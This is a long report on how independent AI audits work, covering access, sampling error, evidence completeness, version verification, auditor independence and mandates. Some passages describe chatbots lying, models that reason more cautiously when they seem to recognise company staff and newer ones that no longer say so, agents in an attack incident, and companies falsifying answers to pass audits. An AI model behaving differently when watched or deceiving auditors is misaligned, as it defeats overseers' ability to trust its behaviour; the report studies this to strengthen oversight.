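*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* took a milder position later that year. It treated black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and did not settle when an auditor needs more access. Black-box tests are easy to repeat, carry less risk of leaks and work on any kind of model.

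Goyal and colleagues tried to measure what each kind of resource is worth in November 2026. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied three things: how much of the audited model the auditor could see, how much data it could collect, and how much computing power it had, measured by the size of the auditor's own network. They ran every combination 64 times on each of three tasks:

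| Task | Models audited | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups | 1,650 small models | 4 to 100 queries per estimate |
| Detect when a developer reports the model's answer to a different input | 1,500 small models | 1 to 1,400 queries per model |
| Detect lies by a chatbot | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | 100 to 3,000 conversations per model |

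Data and computing power mattered most for estimating the fairness gap. More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the auditor's network was large enough to use them, and a larger network reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. Seeing inside the model reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because a fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, and a black-box auditor already has those outputs.

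Access to the model mattered most for detecting manipulated evidence. When asked about one person, the simulated developer reported the model's answer for a similar person with the opposite outcome. The researchers scored the auditors by AUC, the measure used for the sepsis model, on which 0.5 is no better than chance. Auditors who saw only a yes or no stayed at about 0.50 however many questions they asked. Seeing the raw score behind the answer added 0.08 on average. Seeing the model's last internal layer added another 0.06 and its first layer 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. The first layer is closest to the input, so it probably retains traces of whose data the model actually processed. Making more than about 100 queries per model brought little improvement.

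When auditors tested for lies, seeing the internal layer nearest the output raised the AUC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. An auditor with 100 conversations and access to that one layer reached 0.92, while an auditor with 3,000 conversations and no internal access reached 0.90. With 3,000 conversations and one layer, the AUC was 0.98.

The lie detectors did much worse on kinds of lies they had not trained on. With the most access and data, the average AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. Two of the detectors performed at about chance on lies in which a model changes its usual answer because the user has stated a harmful aim. More training data sometimes made the results worse, probably because the detectors learned peculiarities of the kind of lie they trained on.

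These results support Casper's team on manipulation and deception but not on simple measures of discrimination. A bias auditor in New York would probably learn more from complete records of an employer's applicants than from the tool's parameters. Goyal and colleagues conclude that rules should specify access, data and computing power together for each type of audit.

The exact results of these three tasks are a poor guide to real audits. The small models in the first two tasks used only five inputs and synthetic data, whereas Upstart's used more than 1,500 variables. The researchers could also train their auditors on known right answers, which is usually impossible in a real audit. A better method might achieve more with the same resources. The third task used large models, but the lies it tested were staged. None of the tasks tested what an auditor gains from training data, logs or interviews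 with staff, the sources of most of what outsiders know about DUO and OpenAI.

### A disclosure exists

A company that calls its AI system transparent may be making any of six claims. The easiest to check is that it has published what it is required to publish. To check this, an auditor needs a list of the organisations with that duty and a place to find what they publish. The EU's platform audits meet both conditions, because the European Commission names the platforms. Outsiders could therefore tell that Temu and the adult site XNXX had not published their 2025 reports by December.

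New York City has no list of the employers whose hiring tools must be audited. *Null Compliance* found audit reports from 18 of 391 employers but could not determine how many of the others had broken the city's audit law. An auditor would need internal access to each company to find out. A public register of audits would solve this problem only if employers without an audit also had to state why they didn't need one.

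### The published figures follow from the data

An auditor can check a calculation with only the data and the formula, without access to the model. Outsiders can sometimes do part of this from the published report alone. Gerchick and colleagues found hiring audits in which a group's selection rate did not equal the number selected divided by the number who applied, even though all three figures were in the same table. They recorded such figures as published because they considered correcting them outside the scope of their study.

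A correct figure can still mislead if it comes from a small sample. Suppose a hiring tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, a gap of 0.10. Another 200 applicants would give a somewhat different gap by chance, and the usual 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 100 + 0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 100) = 1.96 × 0.07 = 0.14

The true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 0.24 in favour of men to 0.04 in favour of women. The impact ratio for the same applicants is 0.8, exactly at the four-fifths threshold, but the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.59 to 1.09. With 1,000 people in each group, the margin of error for the gap shrinks to 0.04. The auditor would need about 19,000 people in each group to reduce it to 0.01.

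Small samples cause a similar problem when an auditor finds no failures. Suppose an auditor sends a chatbot 300 independent requests, chosen at random from real use, and it handles every one safely. If its true failure rate is *p*, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is about 5% when *p* is 1%. The auditor can therefore be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1%. At a rate just under that, a service that handles a million requests a day could fail nearly 10,000 times daily.

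If a system passes every test, an auditor can divide three by the number of tests to get an approximate upper limit on its failure rate. Ruling out a failure rate above one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. The tests must also be independent. An auditor learns much less from 300 versions of the same question than from 300 different questions, and learns little from either set about rare requests that the sample misses.

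### The data are complete

An auditor who examines only the records a company supplies cannot tell what is missing from them. To check for gaps, the auditor needs evidence the company did not select. Paul Bouchaud tested X's advertising archive by looking up advertisements that real users had already seen, and found little more than half of them there.

METR and Redwood traced 100 randomly chosen messages back to the agents that wrote them. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the message board. But many of the transcripts had gaps, so they contained only a little over 90% of that activity.

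Sampling error applies here too. Even if an auditor traces every message in a random sample of 100 to an agent in the files, nearly 3% of all messages could still have come from agents missing from the files. That may be acceptable for describing how agents usually behaved, but to determine whether any agent stole a password, the auditor needs a much larger sample or a targeted search for the theft.

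Records can also be incomplete without anyone hiding anything. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) describes a company that kept verified copies of 3,413 public web addresses. The company had to exclude 82 because it might have saved only part of the page, and 74 of those copies stopped at exactly the same size limit. A digital signature on such a copy would still be valid. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose that every important record state whether the observation finished, what population it came from, and what the record-keeper left out and why.

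In hiring audits, the most common gap is missing data on applicants' race or sex. An auditor can only calculate how much the applicants with missing data could change the results.

### The version audited is the version in use

Even complete data may describe a model that the company no longer uses. Upstart, for example, updated its lending model before Relman Colfax finished analysing it. New York's employers must renew their audits every year, but Gerchick and colleagues often could not find a version number. When an impact ratio changed between 2023 and 2024, they could not tell whether the vendor had altered the tool or different people had applied. Some of the 2024 reports appeared to use data from the same period as the 2023 reports.

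The 2026 test of Epic's sepsis model largely avoided this problem. The researchers used scores that the live software had produced during patient care, so the vendor had no separate test copy to improve. That design works when the auditor or its partner runs the system, as the hospitals did, but most auditors depend on the company to show them the right model.

#### Why a system may behave better under audit

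A company usually knows when it is being audited, because it schedules the visit, issues the auditor's account and may recognise the test questions. It can then improve the answers it gives the auditor without improving the service. It may also do this unintentionally, for example if engineers fix only the examples they expect an auditor to check.

*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's public advertising library. According to Reuters, Meta tracked the keywords that Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, ran the same searches, and removed what the regulators would have found. The regulators saw a cleaner library, and Meta avoided the cost of checking its advertisers systematically.

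Godinot and colleagues also calculated how few answers a company would have to change to pass a fairness test. Each changed answer moves one group's selection rate by at most one divided by the size of the group, which gives a minimum of:

(true gap − permitted gap) × number of people in the smaller group

Suppose an auditor submits 400 test applicants, half from each group, and the model's gap is 0.01 above the permitted level. The company could hide the excess by changing only 0.01 × 200 = 2 answers. Unequal groups make this easier. If the smaller group has 50 people, the company could hide an excess of 0.10 by changing five answers.

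An auditor can detect falsified answers by including some questions to which it already knows the model's real answer, perhaps from using the public service under another name. If the company changes 2 of 400 answers at random, an auditor with 20 such questions has only about a 10% chance of catching it. If the company has to change 40, the chance rises to 88%. The auditor therefore benefits from anything that forces the company to falsify more answers.

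The protocol that Godinot and colleagues propose hides from the company which answers the audit will use. The company labels a much longer list of test cases than the audit needs and commits to those labels. The auditor then collects the answers for the real audit through private information retrieval, a cryptographic method of fetching entries from a database without revealing which ones. A dishonest company therefore has to alter many more answers to be confident of passing. The protocol requires no change to the model, but a regulator must be able to impose it, and the auditor still needs some genuine answers for comparison. For a welfare model that the public cannot query, those would have to come from real decisions.

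A model can also change its behaviour without any instruction from the company. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko reports on an August 2026 experiment in which researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, gave models the same tasks while varying who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but when the models took the person for an AI company employee, they reasoned longer and more critically and answered more cautiously. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do, which makes the change in behaviour harder to detect.

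These findings weaken one argument for black-box audits. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* says that the results of such audits are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice, but this holds only if neither the company nor the model treats the auditor differently from other users. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors must sample a model when it doesn't think anyone is watching. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replied that checking random conversations does not help people anticipate new problems. Auditors probably need both live samples, which show ordinary behaviour, and staged tests, which can cover dangers that have not yet arisen.

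#### Technical proof of which model ran

Several tools can help an auditor connect a test result to a particular model. Most use a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from a file. Changing a single parameter in a model changes its fingerprint, so the auditor can record the fingerprint during the audit and check a model against it later without keeping a copy of the original.

| Tool | What it can add | What it cannot show |
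|---|---|---|
| Version records | Which version the company says it used on each date, with its fingerprint | Whether the company filled in the record honestly |
| Signed logs, with fingerprints held by an outside witness | That nobody changed an entry after the witness received its fingerprint | Whether the entry was true, or whether some events never reached the log |
| Secure hardware, which runs a program in a sealed part of a chip and reports what ran | That a particular program produced a particular output | Whether the company runs a different model elsewhere |
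| Cryptographic proofs | That a hidden model produced certain outputs or passed a stated test | Whether the test was the right one |

Ghanem and Al-Bander rank evidence by who could have falsified it. An AI agent's own account of its actions is the weakest. A log that the company controls protects against tampering by the agent but not by the company. A log with an outside witness also protects against later changes by the company. Only secure hardware, or eventually a cryptographic proof of the computation, would stop the company from inventing entries.

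Each verification tool changes whom or what auditors must trust. With secure hardware, they must trust the chip's manufacturer. Cryptographic proofs require less trust, because a company can prove a statement about its model without revealing the model. However, they can need a great deal of computing power and the company's active cooperation. Researchers have built such proofs to show that decision trees were trained fairly, which is much simpler than proving how a large language model behaves.

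Proof that the audited model is the one in use has to cover real decisions as well as the audit. A bank could attach the model's fingerprint to each loan decision, using secure hardware so that it could not attach a false one. An auditor could then compare the fingerprints on a random sample of decisions with the fingerprint of the audited version. The model's settings matter as well, because British police could run the same software that the National Physical Laboratory tested and get very different error rates by choosing another threshold.

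### The explanation matches how the system decides

Suppose an auditor wants to check a bank's claim that its model refuses 8% of applicants who would have repaid. The auditor needs a random sample of such applicants and the model's decisions on them. With 1,000 people, the margin of error is less than 2 percentage points. The auditor doesn't need to know why the model refused any of them, and unusual cases have little effect on the average.

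An explanation of one refusal is not based on an average over many decisions, and there is usually no record of the true reason to compare it with. Suppose a simple model refuses anyone who earns less than €30,000 and lives in a certain district. The refusal letter cites low income but omits the district, even though an address elsewhere would also have led to an approval. If an auditor tests the letter by raising the income in a copy of the application, the model approves it and the explanation appears to be correct.

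An auditor with white-box access would see this rule immediately because it has only two conditions. A model with 1,500 variables has more than a million possible pairs of variables, as well as larger combinations. Even if an auditor can trace every step of the calculation, they must still choose how to divide responsibility among variables that combined to produce the result. Different methods can give different answers, so the auditor first needs a criterion for what counts as a true explanation. Relman Colfax faced a related problem with Upstart's model because it could test the variables for proxies but not the combinations the model had created.

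Black-box explanations are even less reliable. Casper's team cites research showing that common methods, which alter an input and watch the output, can misidentify what caused a decision, and that a company can design a system to produce innocent explanations for harmful decisions. A language model's own account of its reasons often does not match the process that produced the decision. Lie detectors cannot yet verify that account, because the ones from Goyal and colleagues did badly on unfamiliar lies.

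Auditors have had more success with general explanations, such as the ranking factors that EY confirmed for YouTube. Confirming those factors helps show how the system works overall, but not why a particular user saw a particular video.

The explanation may also cover only part of the decision. DUO's published criteria described its risk score correctly but left out how caseworkers then chose whom to visit. An auditor who checked the criteria only against the algorithm would have found them accurate.

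If a company has kept the inputs, the model version and the score for a decision, an auditor can rerun the decision and confirm the result. The auditor can also test a bank's explanations by taking 1,000 refusal letters, changing the factor that each letter names, and counting how often the model's decision changes. The resulting error rate shows how often the bank's letters fail this test, but not whether a particular applicant's letter gives the full reason.

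### The company withheld nothing important

No sample or calculation can prove that a company has shown an auditor everything that matters. The auditor may not know that a document exists, and the company often decides what is relevant. Auditors get the best evidence when they can search the company's systems directly, question staff, and compare the company's records with records held by others. PIP's notified body, for example, never compared the company's documents with its invoices for silicone.

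The investigators at OpenAI had to take the company's word that the transcripts were unredacted. But they got a much fuller set after pointing out gaps, so a persistent auditor can reduce the risk of missing evidence even without legal powers.

More documents do not necessarily help an auditor. Chiodo told Krywko that a million documents can be as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors "need access to people, primarily". An engineer can say which test worried the team or which folder holds the results. Chiodo also wants audit teams to include an expert for every role on the development team, so that someone can judge each part of the work, though few audit teams could afford this.

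Auditors increasingly use AI to read what they cannot read themselves, and this creates another blind spot. METR and Redwood relied on an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. Ghanem and Al-Bander use a formula from survey statistics to show why adding more copies of one model helps so little. If *n* reviewers tend to miss the same things, with a correlation of *r* between any two of them, they are worth only this many independent reviewers:

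*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

If the correlation between copies of a model is 0.5, ten copies are equivalent to 1.8 independent reviewers, and no number of copies is equivalent to more than two. The real correlation is uncertain, so the formula only illustrates the problem. A different company's model, or a person who rechecks the most important passages, would be more likely to notice what the copies missed.

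Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September 2026 that outside evaluators work inside frontier companies, with a right to publish and access comparable to what the companies' own risk teams have. This would make it harder for companies to withhold evidence from them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called it "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", because evaluators who share an office with the staff may become reluctant to criticise them. Anthropic could still redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Readers could not check whether the redactions followed this rule unless someone outside the company could see the original.

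Auditors who cannot rule out missing evidence can at least publish a list of what they requested and did not receive. FTI reported that X never supplied the documents behind its risk assessments, and METR reported that it could not query the main model. Casper's team argued that nobody can properly interpret an audit without knowing what access the auditor had, but the New York hiring audits rarely describe that access.

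## When an independent audit should be required

An audit costs money and uses scarce experts, and some claims about an AI system are almost impossible to verify. A law should therefore require an independent audit only if it is likely to do some good. That is a reasonable expectation when five conditions hold:

1. The system can cause serious harm, or harm that is hard to reverse.
2. The people it affects cannot see how it treats them, or cannot avoid it.
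3. The developer or deployer gains from a favourable account of the system.
4. An outsider can check something that matters.
5. Someone will act on the result.

The first condition concerns how long a harm lasts and how widely it spreads. A hiring tool that wrongly rejects an applicant does limited damage if only one employer uses it, but if most employers in a trade use it, the applicant may have to look for work in a different trade.

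People who can notice a fault in an AI system and leave will put pressure on the company themselves. Benefit claimants usually can't do either, which strengthens the case for requiring an independent audit.

The third can apply even when no one is dishonest, as Epic's accuracy figure for its first sepsis model showed. A company that bears the consequences of its own mistakes has more reason to test honestly, but it can still be wrong.

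The fourth condition requires lawmakers to name the claim that the auditor will check. An auditor can test whether a system wrongly flags any group more than 1.25 times as often as another, but not whether the system is ethical.

New York City's hiring law most clearly fails the fifth condition, because employers do not have to respond to a bad result. An audit can still create pressure to act if its findings become public. In the Netherlands, press coverage led the education minister to suspend DUO's risk scoring. But this depended on public findings and a receptive government, so a mandate should at least require publication and name an authority that must respond.

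The last two conditions limit what an audit is worth even when the harm is severe. For a system with a fault, the value of an audit is roughly:

harm the fault would cause × chance that the audit finds it × chance that someone then fixes it

Suppose a fault in a benefits model would cost claimants €2 million. If the audit has a 50% chance of finding the fault and the agency fixes 80% of the faults that auditors report, the audit is worth about €800,000. If the agency fixes only 10% of them, the audit is worth €100,000, which may be less than it costs.

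Money is a poor measure of harm where fundamental rights are at stake. Wrongly stopping the income of 40 people from one minority may cost less in total than delaying 100,000 people by an hour, but the state still owes those 40 people an explanation and a remedy. A system that helps decide someone's income, liberty or right to stay in a country should therefore count as meeting the first condition, whatever the total loss.

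### Four systems compared

| | Benefits-fraud model | Grid controller | Hospital scheduling tool | Spam filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious or lasting harm | Yes: lost income and wrongful accusations | Yes: blackouts and injuries | Usually just longer waits | Rarely more than a missed message |
| People cannot see or avoid it | Yes | Yes, though everyone notices a blackout | Mostly | No: users can check the junk folder or change provider |
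| Gain from a favourable account | Yes | Partly, but blackouts cost the company money too | Partly | Little, because users leave a bad service |
| Something an outsider can check | Errors for each group | Known faults, but not the rarest ones | Waiting times for each group | Share of good messages blocked |
| Someone who will act | A regulator or court, if the law gives it the power | The energy regulator | Hospital managers | The provider |
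| Best response | Require an audit | License and inspect | Consider an audit | No special check |

The case for a mandatory audit is strongest for the benefits-fraud model. The audit has to cover the caseworkers' decisions as well as the software, since most of the disparity at DUO arose when caseworkers chose whom to visit. It also needs a random sample of claims that the model did not flag. Without that sample, the auditor can count wrongful accusations but not the fraud that the model missed.

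The grid controller could do more damage, but a hired auditor is less suited to assessing it. Tens of thousands of tests without a failure would not show how it would behave in the rarest emergencies, because nearly all the tests would be run in simulations that may omit the conditions that cause a blackout. A detailed public report would also help attackers. An energy regulator can examine the system confidentially, require a manual backup and order the company to switch the software off. The EU's AI Act lets the developer of such a controller do the assessment itself.

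A scheduling tool might predict which patients will miss appointments and double-book their slots. If patients without cars miss more appointments, their slots will be double-booked more often, and they will wait longer when they do come. The hospital can check for this in its own records, so an outside audit is worth considering but hard to justify requiring of every hospital. If the tool also sets the order of cancer surgeries, a delay could kill someone, and the hospital should have to commission an outside audit.

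Even a spam filter can meet all five conditions, depending on where it is used. If a benefits agency's filter deletes appeals that arrive just before a deadline, claimants may lose their income without learning why. A law that requires audits for listed decisions will cover this filter, but one that lists types of software probably won't.

### When another remedy works better

A ban makes more sense than an audit when people object to a system even if it works as intended, as Big Brother Watch does to live facial recognition. Whether that objection justifies a ban is a political question that an audit cannot settle, and a good audit result may distract from it.

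Licensing suits systems for which even one failure would be unacceptable. The company must present its evidence before it starts and can lose its license later. The drawbacks are delay, an advantage for large firms that can afford the process, and the need for a new licensing decision whenever the software changes substantially.

Direct government inspection is better than an independent audit when the company may falsify evidence or when the evidence is too sensitive to give to a private firm. PIP's notified body, which always announced its visits, missed a fraud that government inspectors later found. An inspector with legal powers can arrive unannounced and demand records that a hired auditor would have to request.

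### The American debate over mandatory audits

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US Commerce Department agency, asked the public how to hold AI companies accountable. Its *Required Evaluations* (2024) summarises the replies on mandatory audits.

The AFL-CIO, the main American trade union federation, considered voluntary evaluations insufficient. The research group GovAI wanted developers of foundation models (general-purpose models that others build on) to undergo outside audits before and after release. Another commenter, Farley, argued that market incentives favour lax audits, so the government would also have to protect auditors' independence.

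Industry groups mostly preferred self-assessment. The HR Policy Association, which represents large employers' heads of human resources, said that mature standards for measuring bias did not exist and that audits could endanger trade secrets. The trade group TechNet called a mandate premature. BSA, a software industry group, proposed an intermediate option that would require developers and deployers to carry out impact assessments but let them do so themselves.

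The objection about standards is partly right, since missing standards helped delay the EU's rules by more than a year. It is weaker where a company has already published a figure. The Michigan researchers did not need an industry standard to test Epic's accuracy claim. Lawmakers could therefore start by requiring audits of specific published claims and add common limits as they agree on them.

The US Chamber of Commerce estimated that an audit would cost "hundreds of thousands of dollars". The Certification Working Group replied that this is modest compared with the cost of developing an AI system and with the technology's effects. Whether the cost is modest depends on who pays it. A $300,000 audit adds 0.3% to the cost of a model that cost $100 million to develop, but it equals five years of fees for a small lender that rents a scoring tool for $60,000 a year.

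Fees for real projects vary just as much, from nothing for METR's work at OpenAI to up to $1.75 million for Upstart's monitor. Missing a fault can cost much more. The Dutch government will pay about €140 million in refunds and damages for DUO's checks.

NTIA lists several ways to reduce the expense. A central board could develop shared audit standards, auditors could reuse a company's internal records, and the government or trade associations could help companies comply. Auditors could also ask a fixed set of questions instead of obtaining all the underlying data. This would also protect privacy, but it could prevent auditors from following up on something unexpected. For small deployers, the developer could pay for tests of the shared software, and each deployer would pay only for a check of its own results. New York's pooled audits show why each deployer needs its own check.

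NTIA supported requiring independent evaluation "where warranted" and acknowledged the arguments against requiring it regardless of risk. NTIA's *Facilitate internal and independent evaluations* adds that outside evaluation may be necessary for the riskiest systems. NTIA also records a lighter requirement suggested by PwC, an accounting firm that sells assurance, under which companies would have to disclose any third-party assurance or say that there was none.

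Some companies have since moved closer to the supporters. OpenAI told NTIA that voluntary commitments should suffice on issues such as testing before release, but its recent plan for a federal law includes third-party audits. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, now describes outside assessment as a useful complement to internal work "where appropriate", which leaves the developer to decide when it is appropriate.

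By September 2026, CDT was more worried about bad mandates than about having none. It warned that a poorly designed outside assessment system could overlook the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. Its example was New York's hiring law, which it considered too narrow in scope to change what employers do. These warnings imply that a useful mandate would require audits to follow a decision through to the person affected and to include that person's likely injuries in their criteria, and that a company that passes should not automatically be protected from lawsuits.

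### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to hire an outside auditor every year. Auditors had to be certified, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports. Yet plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when the work at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

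Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment on 473 plants, which they ran with the state's pollution regulator. They randomly chose 233 plants for a new system with four features:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
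- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter only 35,000.

The remaining plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at a sample of these plants. The results for airborne particles show how auditors had favoured their clients:

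| Particle readings between 75% and 100% of the legal limit | Plant chose and paid the auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditor | 73% | 39% |
| According to the engineers | 19% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from hiring better auditors.

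The plants' average pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL, the research network behind the study, puts the drop at 28% in its summary, *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. However, the share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The reductions came from the dirtiest plants, which the regulator punished most severely. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate a cost of $1,300 per plant and a benefit of $7,300. Gujarat introduced random assignment across the state in 2015.

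AI audits have the same conflict of interest, since most auditees choose and pay their auditors. Gujarat's old rules on certification and rotation, which resemble the safeguards in many AI proposals, did not keep the auditors honest. The experiment cannot show which of the four features mattered most, though reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy. Duflo and colleagues also caution that the results may not apply to other sectors, or may not last if auditors begin to collude with the people who check their work.

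Repeat checks should work well for AI audits that produce numbers. A second team could recalculate a hiring audit's impact ratios from the original applicant records, and would quickly discover randomly generated scores. If a regulator repeats one audit in five, chosen at random, an auditor who falsifies ten reports has an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of escaping every check. But two honest auditors can disagree about whether a platform's precautions are "reasonable", so a repeat check would reveal less about such judgments.

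An auditor needs much longer to understand a frontier developer than to measure a chimney's emissions, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors to complex clients for more than a year. Random assignment does little good if there are only three qualified firms and all of them hope for work from the same companies. More honest reports will also change little if nobody penalises bad results, as the behaviour of the moderately polluting plants suggests.

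The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes the closest equivalent for AI, a body that would handle accreditation and funding so that companies no longer select their assessors. Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) shows why conflict-of-interest rules may not be enough. It finds that the independence rules of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of AI evaluation organisations, overlook recent employment, past consulting and pending job offers. The rules also allow donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and they cannot stop an evaluator from worrying about future access. These gaps do not prove that any particular evaluation was biased, but METR has admitted that worries about future access affected some of its drafting decisions.

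The White House accord leaves the matter to the companies. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it does not define who may assess a developer or what independence means, so two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties and independent reviews of assessors' work. Desai's company sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from such rules, but the accord does lack these definitions.

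### What an ISO certificate leaves untested

A company can also point to a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the 2023 standard for AI management systems. To earn one, it chooses which activities the certificate will cover, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and effects on people, and selects controls. It must explain why it has adopted or omitted each control in the standard's list. A certifier reads the documents and then checks whether staff follow them. Certificates normally last three years, with a shorter check each year.

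ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for organizations that certify AI management systems. It adds AI-specific rules to the general standard for management system certifiers, including rules on what auditors must know and how to calculate the time an audit needs. A national accreditation body can use it to decide whether a certifier is competent.

Neither standard sets a maximum error rate or requires the certifier to test a model itself. An accreditation body may check the certifier, the certifier may confirm that a software company tests for bias every quarter, and the company may run those tests on unrepresentative data. All three can therefore follow their procedures without finding out how the model treats benefit claimants. The certificate also does not cover an agency that buys the software and sets its own cut-off.

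The Rana Plaza disaster shows how much can depend on an audit's scope. *Informing Possible Futures for the use of Third-Party Audits in AI Regulations* (Faveri and Auld, 2023) recounts that TÜV India had audited a facility in the Bangladeshi factory building against a code of conduct for suppliers. The building collapsed in 2013, killing 1,134 workers. The code did not cover the building's structure, so the auditor had not been asked to assess it.

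A certificate can still make a later audit cheaper, because a certified company should have records, named staff and a list of its AI systems. A law could accept the certificate as evidence of these but also require tests of the system and its results.

### The shortage of auditors

A mandate can also fail because too few people can do the audits. NTIA's *Ecosystem Requirements* (2024) found that the supply of capable evaluators lagged behind AI development. Demand has since grown. California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, according to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Illinois will require yearly audits, but Bramwell (2026) writes in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the law describes "a profession that does not exist".

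The Dutch national government had 120 AI systems in regular use in 2024. If a team of four needs three months for a thorough audit, it can complete four a year, so auditing every system annually would take roughly 30 teams, or 120 people. This estimate excludes Dutch cities and private companies.

New auditors also need a rare mix of skills. Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025), in *Going pro?*, interviewed 15 practitioners and experts, who broadly agreed that the work requires technical and legal knowledge and experience in risk management. They disagreed about who should accredit or certify auditors. Groves and colleagues recommend separate training tracks for different fields, since auditing a bank's model differs from auditing a social network.

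Auditors also often have to design their own tests. *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, by fathomai, quotes a consultant who worked for a car company that feared its AI would distract drivers. No existing benchmark covered that risk, so the consultant had to design a test for it. Agents are even harder to test because they can encounter so many different situations.

A mandate can attract people to auditing, as New York's did. But Faveri and Auld warn that competition between auditors can lower quality, and a sudden deadline makes this more likely because companies will hire whoever is available. Lawmakers could begin with systems that make decisions about income, liberty or medical care, and extend the requirement to other systems as more auditors qualify. They could also register auditors, as one California bill proposes, so that companies know which ones they may hire.

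### When the audit should take place

When an AI system could cause harm that is hard to undo, the first audit should come before the system affects anyone, but it cannot be the only one. Amsterdam's welfare model looked fair on old cases and then showed the opposite bias on live applications. A sensible schedule would be an audit before launch, a limited trial, and a second audit of the trial's results.

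Yearly audits are easy to enforce but slow to catch new faults. If a fault is equally likely to appear on any day, it will exist for an average of six months before the next yearly audit, or six weeks if audits are quarterly. Full quarterly audits would be too expensive for most companies, but repeating a few automated tests may not be. Desai describes a new certification for AI agents that includes quarterly retesting.

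Retraining a model, changing its threshold or using it on a different population should trigger a new audit, regardless of the audit schedule. Britain's police chiefs raised the threshold for face searches and reversed the decision a month later, so a yearly audit might have missed both changes. After a small update, it could be enough to repeat the tests that the update might affect. After a serious incident, an outside investigator should also examine how staff responded. OpenAI's agreement with METR and Redwood excluded the staff response.

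### Finding the systems to audit

An authority cannot enforce an audit requirement for systems it doesn't know about. In a follow-up audit published on August 27, 2026, the New York State Comptroller found that New York City still had no complete inventory of the AI tools its agencies use. According to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026), the city relies on agencies to report their own tools, and risk assessments are partly voluntary. The city also has no formal way for the public to raise concerns.

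Smart Cities Dive reports that the city had only partly carried out each of the three recommendations the Comptroller made in 2023. The city still had no requirements for approving AI tools and no procedures for monitoring their accuracy and bias. An auditor could therefore find that an agency has neither a full list of its AI systems nor any criteria for judging them.

The city replied that its annual report in March had documented a record number of algorithmic tools. A longer list is progress, but it does not show how many tools are missing. City law also required the city to set up an Office of Algorithmic Accountability by June to assess agencies' tools and take complaints. City Hall said in August that it had budgeted for six positions, but it had announced nothing further about the office's work.

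New York State also struggles to track its agencies' use of AI. Route Fifty's *New York Is struggling to track its own AI use* (2026) describes an earlier audit in which the Comptroller blamed "non-existent training" for leaving agencies poorly equipped to identify AI and predicted that the state's inventory would be incomplete. The state updated its policy in response, but reporting gaps remain.

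Better training will not help if officials disagree about what counts as AI. Simple scoring rules like DUO's might not appear on an AI inventory. An agency could instead list every decision in which software scores, ranks or selects people. Auditors could check that list against purchasing records and payments to software suppliers, which would reveal many unreported tools. This check would miss a spreadsheet that a caseworker built at no cost, because there would be no purchase or payment to find.
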